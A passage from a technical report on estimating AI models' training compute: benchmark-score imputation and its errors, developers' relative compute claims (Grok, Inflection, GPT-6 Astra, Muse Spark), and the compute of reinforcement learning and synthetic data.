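| Llama 3 70B, with family | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 times too high |
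| Llama 3 405B, with family | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 times too high |

Epoch AI reports a mean error of a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The mean is the simple average of the seven factors in the last column. With so few cases, the interval is little more than the range from the best result to just past the worst.

Five of the seven estimates are too high, including the two worst. The estimates miss because the method attributes differences in efficiency to differences in compute. DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model, scored 42% on GPQA Diamond, the same as Nvidia's dense Nemotron-4 340B, which took 18 times as much compute to train. Estimates based only on scores will be too high for efficient models like DeepSeek-V2 and too low for inefficient ones.

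The test is discouraging for anyone using imputation to check the EU threshold. Two of the five rows with a true value below 10²⁵ FLOP had imputed values above it. The test included only one model that was actually above the threshold, Llama 3 405B, and no closed models.

### Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o

The table applies the upper end of Epoch AI's error interval, a factor of 5, in both directions.

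| Model | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 8.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 7.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 7.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.9 × 10²⁶ |

All three ranges extend below 10²⁵ FLOP, so scores alone can't establish that any of these models passed the threshold. Other evidence helps with two of them. Epoch AI says Claude 3 Opus is known to be similar in compute to GPT-4, which it puts at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, there is the cost remark discussed in the previous section. Epoch AI also gives a range of 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when explaining its figure for Claude Opus 4, and the imputed value is near the top of that range.

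Claude 3.5 Sonnet also shows why Epoch AI takes a median over several benchmarks. The June 2024 version scored 56% on GPQA Diamond, 5 points more than Llama 3.1 405B, a lead that implies training compute of 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, it led Llama by only one point. Scores on that benchmark rise by about 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, so the one-point lead implies 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half the GPQA Diamond estimate.

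### Small errors in scores

At 12 points per tenfold increase, an error in the score changes the compute estimate by:

10^(error in points / 12)

A 3-point error therefore changes the estimate by a factor of 1.8, and a 6-point error by a factor of 3.2. Errors of this size are common. Epoch AI lists a standard deviation of about 3 points for both Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B on GPQA Diamond. Differences in the prompt or test settings can add more error, so an estimator should avoid mixing developers' own scores with independent ones. A 3-point error on MATH Level 5 changes the estimate by a factor of only 1.5, but scores on that test follow compute much less closely.

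The calculation above treats the curve as a straight line, which works only near the middle. Suppose a four-option test has a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100% and a slope of 12 points per tenfold increase at the midpoint. The same 3-point error then has these effects:

| Measured score | Effect of 3 points less | Effect of 3 points more |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Divides the estimate by 31 | Multiplies it by 6.4 |
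| 40% | Divides by 2.7 | Multiplies by 2.3 |
| 62.5% | Divides by 1.8 | Multiplies by 1.8 |
| 85% | Divides by 2.3 | Multiplies by 2.7 |
| 95% | Divides by 6.4 | Multiplies by 31 |

The formula can't estimate compute from a score at or below the level of random guessing. Llama 2 70B scored 25% on GPQA Diamond and DeepSeek LLM 67B scored 21%, so the test can't distinguish either from a far smaller model. Yi-1.5-34B scored 6%, much worse than guessing. Epoch AI explains that some models fail to understand the question format, in which case the score has little to do with compute.

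The ceiling can be well below 100% if a test contains mistakes. In *Included benchmarks*, Epoch AI reports errors in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, a set of advanced mathematics questions. A perfect model would therefore score about 57%, and a score of 50% would be about 88% of the way to the ceiling rather than near the middle of the curve.

Using more benchmarks reduces random errors, but it can't remove an error that affects them all. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, so a model that does well on one usually does well on the others. If a developer found a more efficient way to train, its model's scores would rise on most tests, and the median across benchmarks would rise too.

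### Progress in algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a model trained a year after the reference models performs as well as a reference model trained with g times as much compute. Imputation then overestimates the newer model's compute by a factor of g.

Published values of g vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8 months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. It also quotes a guess of about 4 from Dario Amodei. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates 6 for leading models. The forum post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 or 60, depending on the averaging method.

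| Efficiency gain per year | Overestimate after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 6 | 36 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 260 |
| 60 | 7.7 | 60 | 3,600 |

These rates measure different things. The lowest covers only pre-training. The highest two track the model trained with the least compute at each capability level, which may owe its performance partly to better post-training or to text written by a larger model. One reader objected that the post's results depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which he thought had used compute inefficiently. The post's author repeated the analysis without them and got 16 and 44, and the reader withdrew the claim. A more serious problem is that the annual gain among models with the best-supported compute figures ranged from 1.2 to about 19,000, depending on the capability level. Two wrong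 entries in Epoch AI's database had also raised an early version of the result to about 200.

For a closed frontier model, 6 is a reasonable central value, because such a model seldom reaches its score with the least compute possible. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year after the reference set would then appear to have taken 2.4 × 10²⁶. But the error can be larger. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than Qwen2.5-72B 7.5 months later, with about a tenth of the compute. The newer model was using its reasoning mode, but the two base models, before training to follow instructions or reason, also had very similar scores. Li also found that GPQA Diamond scores at a fixed model size rise by about 2 points a month. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, a year of that rise would inflate an estimate by a factor of 100, although some of the rise comes from training on more tokens, which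 does take more compute.

Dividing the imputed value by g corrects it but adds the uncertainty in g. Ho and colleagues' range for g is 1 to 50, or a factor of 7 either side of 7. If the errors are independent, combining that with the factor of 5 from the leave-one-out test gives an uncertainty of a factor of about 13 after one year.

Epoch AI didn't estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from benchmark scores because the model came out later than the others it had estimated this way. It did make such an estimate for GPT-4.5, which a later section discusses. For older models, the bias reverses and the method underestimates compute. Comparing GPT-4's GPQA Diamond score with Llama 3.1 405B's gives 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about one-seventeenth of Epoch AI's hardware-based estimate.

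### Distillation and training for the test

A distilled model learns from the outputs of a larger parent model, so its scores partly reflect compute that the developer spent on the parent. Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro. According to Epoch AI's data, Flash scored 49% on GPQA Diamond by September 2024, while the first version of Pro had scored 45%. The usual slope would imply that Flash took twice as much compute as Pro. Since the parent's training doesn't count toward a distilled model's training compute as defined here, the estimate for Flash would be far too high.

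Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer used distillation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception because Amodei said Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model in training it. The data Epoch AI published includes no such assurance from OpenAI about GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o on MATH Level 5, at 48%, but scored 9 points lower on GPQA Diamond. The MATH scores therefore imply that the two models used equal compute, while the GPQA scores imply that GPT-4o mini used 5.6 times less.

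Scores can also rise because test questions leaked into the training data (contamination) or because the developer trained heavily on similar problems. Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 23% to 58% on MATH Level 5 between its May and September 2024 versions. At 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gain would take about 115 times as much compute. Google is very unlikely to have made that increase in four months, and better post-training on mathematics is a more plausible explanation. On GPQA Diamond, the same update added only 8 points, equivalent to 4.6 times as much compute. Such a large disagreement suggests that at least one of the tests no longer measures what it did for the reference models.

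Readers of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* argued that both problems are worse in newer models. Its author accepted them as limitations but didn't measure them. Tests released after a model finished training guard against leaked questions, but not against training on similar ones.

### Why reasoning models don't fit

Because reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 use extra compute while answering, their scores can rise sharply with little extra training.

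Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) fitted a curve to OpenAI's earlier models and used it to convert o1's GPQA Diamond score into training compute. The score corresponded to about 9 times GPT-4o's compute, but the true increase was most likely less than 20%. If GPT-4o used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, this method would give 3.4 × 10²⁶ for o1, when the true figure was probably at most about 4.6 × 10²⁵. Across other tests and models, the apparent increase ranged from 1 to 100 times.

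Turning off a model's reasoning mode doesn't remove all the effects of reasoning training on its benchmark scores. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it assumed to be the same model with added reasoning training. About half of the improvement remained when the newer model answered without extended thinking. Even then, it wrote two to three times as much text as its predecessor.

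An estimator could instead use tests on which reasoning makes no difference. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined. Reasoning hardly helped on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, or on a creative writing test. But Ho and colleagues found that Gemini models do better on GeoBench than their general capability predicts and several Claude models do worse, so an estimate from that test would depend partly on who made the model. Progress in algorithms also has little effect on scores in Li's test of obscure facts, but that test measures the number of parameters rather than compute.

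### Combined capability indices

A combined index can reduce the weaknesses that come from using one test at a time. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope, so a hard test can separate strong models after an easy one has reached its ceiling. The approach became the Epoch Capabilities Index, which by 2026 covered 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

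The index is a better measure of capability, but converting capability to compute still requires b, the model's efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimated b for models whose compute they knew. To estimate a closed model's compute this way, an outsider would already have to know its b.

Their published scores show that the conversion can fail badly. On the average slope from three Llama families, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units. GPT-5 scored 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, so GPT-5 should have taken 28 times as much compute. Yet in a piece listed in *AI software progress*, Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The index also put GPT-4o mini within 0.01 units of Claude 3 Opus.

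The slope is itself uncertain. The slope from the Llama 2 family gives a ratio of 16 for GPT-5, while the slope from Llama 3.1 gives 106. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 differed so much from the older families.

The current index is even less suitable for estimating compute in one respect, because Epoch AI takes a model's best score on each test across all its thinking settings. This is sensible for measuring what a model can do, but the score then includes the full benefit of reasoning. The choice of tests still matters. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Fable leads 167 to 164 on software engineering. An estimator would conclude from the overall index that Astra took more compute than Fable, but the software tests would suggest the opposite.

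No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fixed the method for reasoning models. Correcting for an average rate of progress has also become harder, because an efficiency rate measured on older models may no longer apply. In a report listed in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI found in April 2026 that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, mainly because of reasoning models.

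For a closed model from 2026, a compute estimate imputed from benchmark scores is most useful as a loose upper limit, because progress in algorithms, distillation and reasoning all push the estimate up. The limit holds only if the model is at least as efficient as the reference set.

### Using imputed values in other research

Compute values imputed from benchmark scores distort studies of how performance depends on compute. A model with imputed compute lies on or near the fitted curve because the estimate came from that curve, so adding it to the data makes the relationship look tighter without providing new evidence. Suppose compute explains 60% of the variation in scores among 20 models. Adding 20 models with imputed compute and the same spread of compute, all exactly on the fitted line, would raise that to 75%.

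Imputed values can also hide progress in algorithms. The method gives every closed model the efficiency of the reference set, so a researcher who compared these models over time would find little change in efficiency.

Epoch AI therefore advises researchers to exclude imputed values from any analysis of how compute relates to benchmark scores, and its database has a field for filtering them out. Its own GPQA Diamond data leaves the compute blank for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The same filter is needed for analyses like *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, which compares Epoch AI's compute estimates with the length of tasks that models can complete.

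Using imputed values to study compute over time is less of a problem because it isn't circular. Epoch AI included 11 imputed values in a comparison of how fast training compute had grown in China and elsewhere, and found that they made no noticeable difference. Imputed values can still exaggerate growth if compute is overestimated most for the newest models.

Excluding the imputed values also has a drawback, because it removes many of the leading closed models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* has no usable compute figure for o1, so Grok 3 is the first model in its data to reach o1's level of capability. The post acknowledges that o1 plausibly reached that level first with less compute, in which case the later fall in the compute needed looks steeper than it was.

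## Interpreting claims such as "ten times the previous model"

Developers who keep a model's training compute secret sometimes compare it with another model's. If there is a figure for the other model, one multiplication gives an estimate:

training compute = multiple × the other model's compute

Someone who makes a relative claim often knows the true number, so the claim may be better evidence than benchmark scores. But speakers rarely say what grew tenfold, and the possible meanings lead to very different estimates.

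### What grew, compared with what, and who said so

Suppose a company trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and announces a successor with "ten times the compute".

| What grew tenfold | Further assumption | Successor's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Raw FLOP | – | 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Effective compute | New methods are 4 times as efficient | 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Number of chips | New chips are 2.3 times as fast; same training time | 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
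| Speed of the cluster | Training took half as long | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning only | It was 5% of the first model's compute | 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The highest figure is 16 times the lowest. Effective compute is raw FLOP multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference model. It is a sensible way to track capability, since better algorithms and more FLOP both improve a model. But an estimate of training compute needs the raw figure, which in this example rose only 2.5 times. The last row follows from a short formula, where the share is the part of the old model's compute that grew:

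total multiple = 1 + share × (multiple − 1)

The base of the comparison can be just as unclear. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) describes Grok 3 as trained with "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models" without naming them. It compares Grok 3's scores with those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, among others, and GPT-4o took about 11 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. The hardware rules out DeepSeek-V3 as the base, because 100,000 H100s could do ten times its training in about 10 days. xAI also wrote that Grok 3 was still in training, so even a precise multiple might not have described the finished model.

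It also matters whether the speaker could have known both numbers. A developer knows the compute of its own models, but when it compares one of them with a rival's, it probably relies on a leak or an outside estimate for the rival's figure. In that case, the estimator should multiply the claimed ratio by the figure the developer used, if anyone can find it, even if a better estimate has since appeared.

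### How errors build up

An estimate from a relative claim inherits the error of the base model's figure and adds the vagueness of the multiple. If the two errors are independent, they combine in the same way as those for parameter and token counts. Take a base model known to within a factor of 3, and let "an order of magnitude" mean anything from 5 to 20 times, a factor of 2 either way:

| Claims in the chain | Error if independent | Error if all in the same direction |
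|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 6 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 12 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 24 |

The last column matters when all the claims come from one company. If its executives habitually quote effective compute, every link errs upwards.

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of Claude Opus 4 through a chain of this kind, although the links are its own guesses, not statements by Anthropic. It starts with 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, suggests that Anthropic may have scaled up Sonnet 4 from it, and reasons that Opus 4 is larger still. It arrives at 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Both ranges span a factor of 4, so the final range includes no added uncertainty from the guesses in between and is probably too narrow, though Epoch AI does label the estimate speculative.

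### Inflection-2.5

In March 2024 the start-up Inflection AI announced a model that approached GPT-4's performance. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024) puts its training at 40% of GPT-4's FLOP. This is a better claim than most, because it names the base model and the unit. With Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, it gives:

0.4 × (2.1 × 10²⁵) = 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* had already reported that Inflection-2.5's weaker predecessor was trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP on 5,000 H100s, which would take 58 days at 40% of the chips' 16-bit peak. Epoch AI assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least as much compute, and raised its estimate to 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, from just under the EU threshold to right on it.

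The mismatch suggests that one of the inputs is slightly off, probably the figure for GPT-4. If Inflection-2.5 took 10²⁵ FLOP and that was 40% of GPT-4's compute, GPT-4 took 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only 19% more than Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI rates that estimate as low-precision, so a 19% error would not be surprising. Inflection AI may also have used a different figure for GPT-4. OpenAI had not published one, and the programmer Willison (2024) remarked in *Inflection-2.5* that he wasn't aware GPT-4's compute was public knowledge.

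It is also possible that only Epoch AI's assumption is wrong. Inflection AI advertised the model's efficiency, and a better model can take less compute than its predecessor. "About 10²⁵" could also be 8.4 × 10²⁴ rounded up. Choosing between the two figures hardly changes the estimate, but the adjusted figure is no more precise than the GPT-4 figure behind it.

Inflection AI's announcement put Inflection-1 at about 4% of GPT-4's training compute and Inflection-2.5 at about 40%. Inflection-2.5 therefore took about ten times as much compute as Inflection-1, however much GPT-4 took.

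### xAI's multiples for Grok 3 and Grok 4

At the launch of Grok 3, xAI researchers said its training compute was 10 to 15 times Grok 2's, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025). This comparison was clearer than the one in the written announcement. Epoch AI estimates 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Grok 2, which gives 3.0 to 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3.

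R&D World applies the same two multiples to the speed of the Colossus cluster, describing it as ten times as powerful as xAI's previous supercomputer, or closer to 15 times according to Musk. If xAI meant cluster speed, the multiple for total compute also depends on how long each run lasted. R&D World also reports that Grok 3 used about 200 million chip-hours. Reaching 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP (ten times) in that many chip-hours would require 42% utilization of the 16-bit peak, and reaching 4.5 × 10²⁶ (15 times) would require 63%. The lower multiple therefore looks more likely, and Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ looks high.

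xAI made several claims about Grok 4 in July 2025, and most of them concern reinforcement learning:

| Claim about Grok 4 | Speaker | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the training of Grok 2 | Elon Musk | Two tenfold steps, the second probably in reinforcement learning |
| 10 times Grok 3's reinforcement learning | xAI | Reinforcement learning |
| 10 times any rival's reinforcement learning | Jimmy Ba, xAI co-founder | Reinforcement learning |
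| Reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" | xAI | Reinforcement learning, in an unstated unit |
| 6 times the compute efficiency | xAI | Infrastructure and algorithms |

The first and third come from Buntz's *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields* (2025), the second from Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, and the last two from xAI's *Grok 4* (2025).

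Taken literally, Musk's multiple gives 3.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP. xAI couldn't have done that much training. About 185 days passed between the end of Grok 3's pre-training and the release of Grok 4. To reach that total, all 200,000 chips in Colossus would have had to run at 95% of their peak 16-bit speed for the whole period. Using 8-bit arithmetic would halve that percentage, but training Grok 4 would still have occupied the entire cluster for six months.

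Musk described the hundredfold increase as one order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and another from Grok 3 to Grok 4. The first step was mostly pre-training. The second appears to be the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, so multiplying the two steps treats Grok 3's reinforcement learning as if it were all of its training.

A rough reconstruction starts from Grok 3's pre-training, P. Assume that Grok 4 had the same amount of pre-training, which is plausible because Musk later said both models were based on one with 3 trillion parameters. If Grok 4's reinforcement learning also took P, and Grok 3's took a tenth of that, then:

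- Grok 3 = P + 0.1P = 1.1P
- Grok 4 = P + P = 2P

Grok 4 therefore took about 1.8 times as much compute as Grok 3. If "pretraining scale" refers to chip-hours, the increase is smaller, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI assumes 5–20% utilization for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pre-training in its study of research spending. At the midpoints of those ranges, reinforcement learning yields half as many FLOP per chip-hour as pre-training, and Grok 4's compute would be 1.4 times Grok 3's.

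Starting from 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3, this puts Grok 4 at 4.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 14 to 18 times Grok 2 rather than 100. Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ falls within that range, but this is weak support because Epoch AI also relied largely on xAI's public statements, which it calls "often vague". If Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, the same reasoning gives 6.6 to 8.4 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which is above Epoch AI's estimate. Its two estimates taken together therefore fit xAI's account less well than either does alone.

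Ba's comparison with rivals doesn't help the estimate, because other companies don't publish their reinforcement learning compute either. The sixfold efficiency gain can't be used as a multiplier because xAI didn't separate the effect of better infrastructure, which gets more FLOP out of each chip-hour, from that of better algorithms, which get more capability out of each FLOP.

### Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark* (Meta, 2026) claims that the company can now reach the same capabilities with over ten times less compute than its earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick. VentureBeat took this to mean that Muse Spark itself used less than a tenth of Maverick's compute.

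Meta's claim is about its training methods. The company trained a series of small models with its new methods, fitted a scaling law to them, and compared how many FLOP the old and new methods need to reach a given level of performance. This shows how much compute Meta would need to match Maverick today, but Meta trained beyond that level and published no figure for the compute it used.

If Maverick had taken 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train (an invented figure), VentureBeat's reading would put Muse Spark below 2 × 10²³ FLOP. A thousand H100s could do that in six days at 40% utilization, and so little compute is hardly credible for a model that Meta presents as a competitor to the best. On the correct reading, 2 × 10²³ FLOP is roughly what the new methods would need to equal Maverick. If Muse Spark's pre-training produced a more capable model, it took more than that, so the figure is a rough minimum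 and VentureBeat was wrong to treat it as a maximum.

The claim also covers only pre-training. VentureBeat attributes the saving to "thought compression", but Meta uses that term for a change during reinforcement learning that leads the model to reason in fewer tokens, which saves compute when the model answers questions.

Meta's figure is still useful for benchmark imputation. If Muse Spark's pre-training is more than ten times as efficient as Maverick's, using Maverick as the reference model would make the estimate for Muse Spark more than ten times too high. The exact factor is uncertain because Meta measured it on small models, and the advantage may differ at full size.

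### GPT-6 Astra

Axios reports that OpenAI called Astra's training its largest run ever. This compares the run with every earlier OpenAI run, but any multiple above 1 would fit the claim. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more specific about the unit. PC Gamer quotes him as calling it "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs".

Brockman's remark also means that OpenAI's earlier runs, including GPT-4.5, can't have used more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, so if Astra used 100,000 B200s, its cluster was 2.3 to 5.7 times as fast as GPT-4.5's.

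Uncertainty about the length of the runs widens the range. Using Epoch AI's 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5 and the unsourced 90 to 120 days that Infobae reported for Astra, Astra's training compute was between 1.2 and 7.6 times GPT-4.5's, assuming equal utilization. "Largest ever" is probably true of FLOP as well as chips, but the increase could be fairly small. The claim doesn't improve on the direct hardware estimate for Astra, and converting the multiple into FLOP would add the uncertainty about GPT-4.5's compute.

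### Guessing from version numbers

Some people have estimated compute from a model's name alone. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number version of GPT. Applied to GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, this pattern gives about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5 and 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5, roughly what some forecasters expected.

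Checking the available hardware would have cast doubt on the figure for GPT-5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI calculates that a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would need about 800,000 H100s for months. He estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, which it also needed for experiments and serving customers.

Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, based on evidence covered in the next section. The guess based on the name was at least ten times too high if GPT-4.5 took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and more than 30 times too high if it took 6.4 × 10²⁵, the figure in Epoch AI's table. OpenAI had shifted its effort to post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that new post-training techniques allowed the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training.

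Companies also choose names after they see how good a model is. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5, in which case the ".5" reflects disappointing results more than a planned amount of compute. xAI's names don't follow a fixed multiple either. Grok 3 used at least ten times as much compute as Grok 2, while Grok 4 probably used less than twice as much as Grok 3.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5, and Astra's hardware suggests that it did. But two successive 100-fold increases from GPT-4 would have put GPT-6 at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The hardware-based range for Astra, 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is 170 to 800 times lower.

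## Adding reinforcement learning and synthetic data

For models released before late 2024, an operation count that covered only pre-training left out very little of the training compute. Epoch AI estimates that most language models then took about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Post-training's share grew with reasoning models, because developers found that extra reinforcement learning made them much better at mathematics and programming. For at least one open model from 2026, reinforcement learning may have taken as much compute as pre-training.

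In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same problem, each often thousands of tokens long. Software scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers takes compute that pre-training on existing text doesn't require.

### Counting the operations

Writing a token takes a forward pass, and learning from it takes a forward and a backward pass:

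reinforcement learning compute = 2 × N × tokens generated + 6 × N × tokens trained on

tokens generated = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt

Every attempt at a task counts toward the total, including repeat attempts at the same task. If the developer trains once on everything the model generates, the total is 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, with 2 for generating the token and 6 for training on it. Some methods also run each answer through a fixed copy of the model, which adds another 2. Developers often discard attempts, for example when all the answers to a problem get the same score and comparing them teaches the model nothing. A discarded token adds only the 2 FLOP per active parameter used to generate it.

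Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, an open model from 2025 with 14 billion parameters, has nearly all the inputs. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gives 90 training steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts at each. Epoch AI read the average length, roughly 10,000 tokens, off a chart:

90 × 64 × 8 × 10,000 = 4.6 × 10⁸ tokens

8 × (1.4 × 10¹⁰) × (4.6 × 10⁸) = 5.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Epoch AI estimated about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP because it used 6 FLOP per parameter per token and left out the compute used for generation. Either figure is less than 0.01% of the model's pre-training compute.

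The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 is a larger example. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version trained on about 18.7 billion tokens during reinforcement learning. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, that is 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes 5.5 trillion tokens of initial pre-training and another 0.3 trillion in later stages, or 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reinforcement learning added about 0.4% to that total. Even if the model wrote four tokens for every one it trained on, the share would stay below 1%.

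Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct a project's unreported chip-hours. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes the number of problems and attempts per step from published settings and reads the number of steps off training curves. For one small model, it estimates generation time by scaling a larger version's time by model size. Developers of closed models publish none of these inputs, so outsiders usually have to start from hardware or from a guessed share of pre-training compute.

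### Why chip-hours give a different picture

Relative to pre-training, Olmo's reinforcement learning looks about 20 times larger in chip-hours than in FLOP. Morrison and colleagues record 96,561 H100-hours for the post-training specific to the reasoning model, most of it reinforcement learning. That is 8.6% of the 1.12 million hours for the base model. At peak 16-bit speed, those chips could have done 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, so the operation count implies a utilization of about 1.4%, compared with about 30% for Olmo's initial pre-training by the same calculation.

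Part of the reason is the memory limit on text generation described earlier. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) compared generation with training passes on a small model, using the same batch size and length limit, and found that generation took substantially more resources. For Olmo, generating a batch took about eight times as long as training on it, and the training chips were idle about 75% of the time. Generation accounted for only a quarter of the FLOP in the count above, but 87% of the energy used in the reasoning model's own post-training.

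Assuming 5–20% utilization for reinforcement learning, as Epoch AI usually does, would have overestimated Olmo's compute by a factor of at least 3.5. A range of 2–20% seems safer for an outsider. The table uses this range for the three models whose chip time is known and token counts for the other two.

| Model | Evidence | Reinforcement learning compute (FLOP) | Relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
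| Phi-4-reasoning | 460 million tokens | 5 × 10¹⁹ | Under 0.01% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 18.7 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 0.4% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100-hours | 1.0 × 10²² to 1.0 × 10²³ | 0.03–0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 H800-hours | 7 × 10²¹ to 7 × 10²² | 0.2–2% |
| Beam | 294,000 GB300-days | 1.1 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 35–350% |

Llama-Nemotron Ultra is an Nvidia reasoning model derived from Llama 3.1 405B. R1-Zero is an experimental model that DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of its pre-training compute, measured in chip-hours. The share measured in FLOP is probably smaller. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for the full R1 model was about 20% of pre-training compute, and a later section explains how DeepSeek's own disclosure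 affected that estimate.

Beam is the only 2026 model in the table and the only one whose reinforcement learning used an amount of compute comparable to its pre-training. At 6% utilization, near the middle of the range, the two stages would have used about the same amount. The top of the range is unlikely, since even Beam's pre-training averaged only 13%. But at 12% utilization, reinforcement learning would have brought Beam's total to 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the pre-training figure.

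The chip-hours used in an estimate also have to come from the final run. Morrison and colleagues found that 91–93% of the chip-hours for Olmo's reinforcement learning went to development, so counting all of them would overestimate the final run's compute by a factor of 11 to 14. Compute can also differ between versions of a model. For Olmo 3.1, Ettinger and colleagues continued the reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 chips, which added 113,000 chip-hours. That is more than Morrison and colleagues record for all the post-training specific to the reasoning model.

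### Generating synthetic data

The tokens a model writes during reinforcement learning are part of its training run, while synthetic data made beforehand has to be added only when checking the EU threshold. If the model that generates the data has M active parameters:

generation compute = 2 × M × tokens kept / share kept

Dividing by the share kept adds the discarded samples. If the generator rewrites existing text, it also has to read that text, at another 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Comparing generation with the 6ND rule gives a quick test:

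generation / pre-training = (M / N) × synthetic share / (3 × share kept)

The synthetic share is the number of synthetic tokens kept, divided by D. Training on the same synthetic text more than once doesn't add to the compute used to generate it, so each token counts once in the numerator.

| Generator's size relative to the new model | Synthetic share | Share kept | Generation relative to pre-training |
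|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| Same size | 20% | 100% | 7% |
| Same size | 50% | 50% | 33% |
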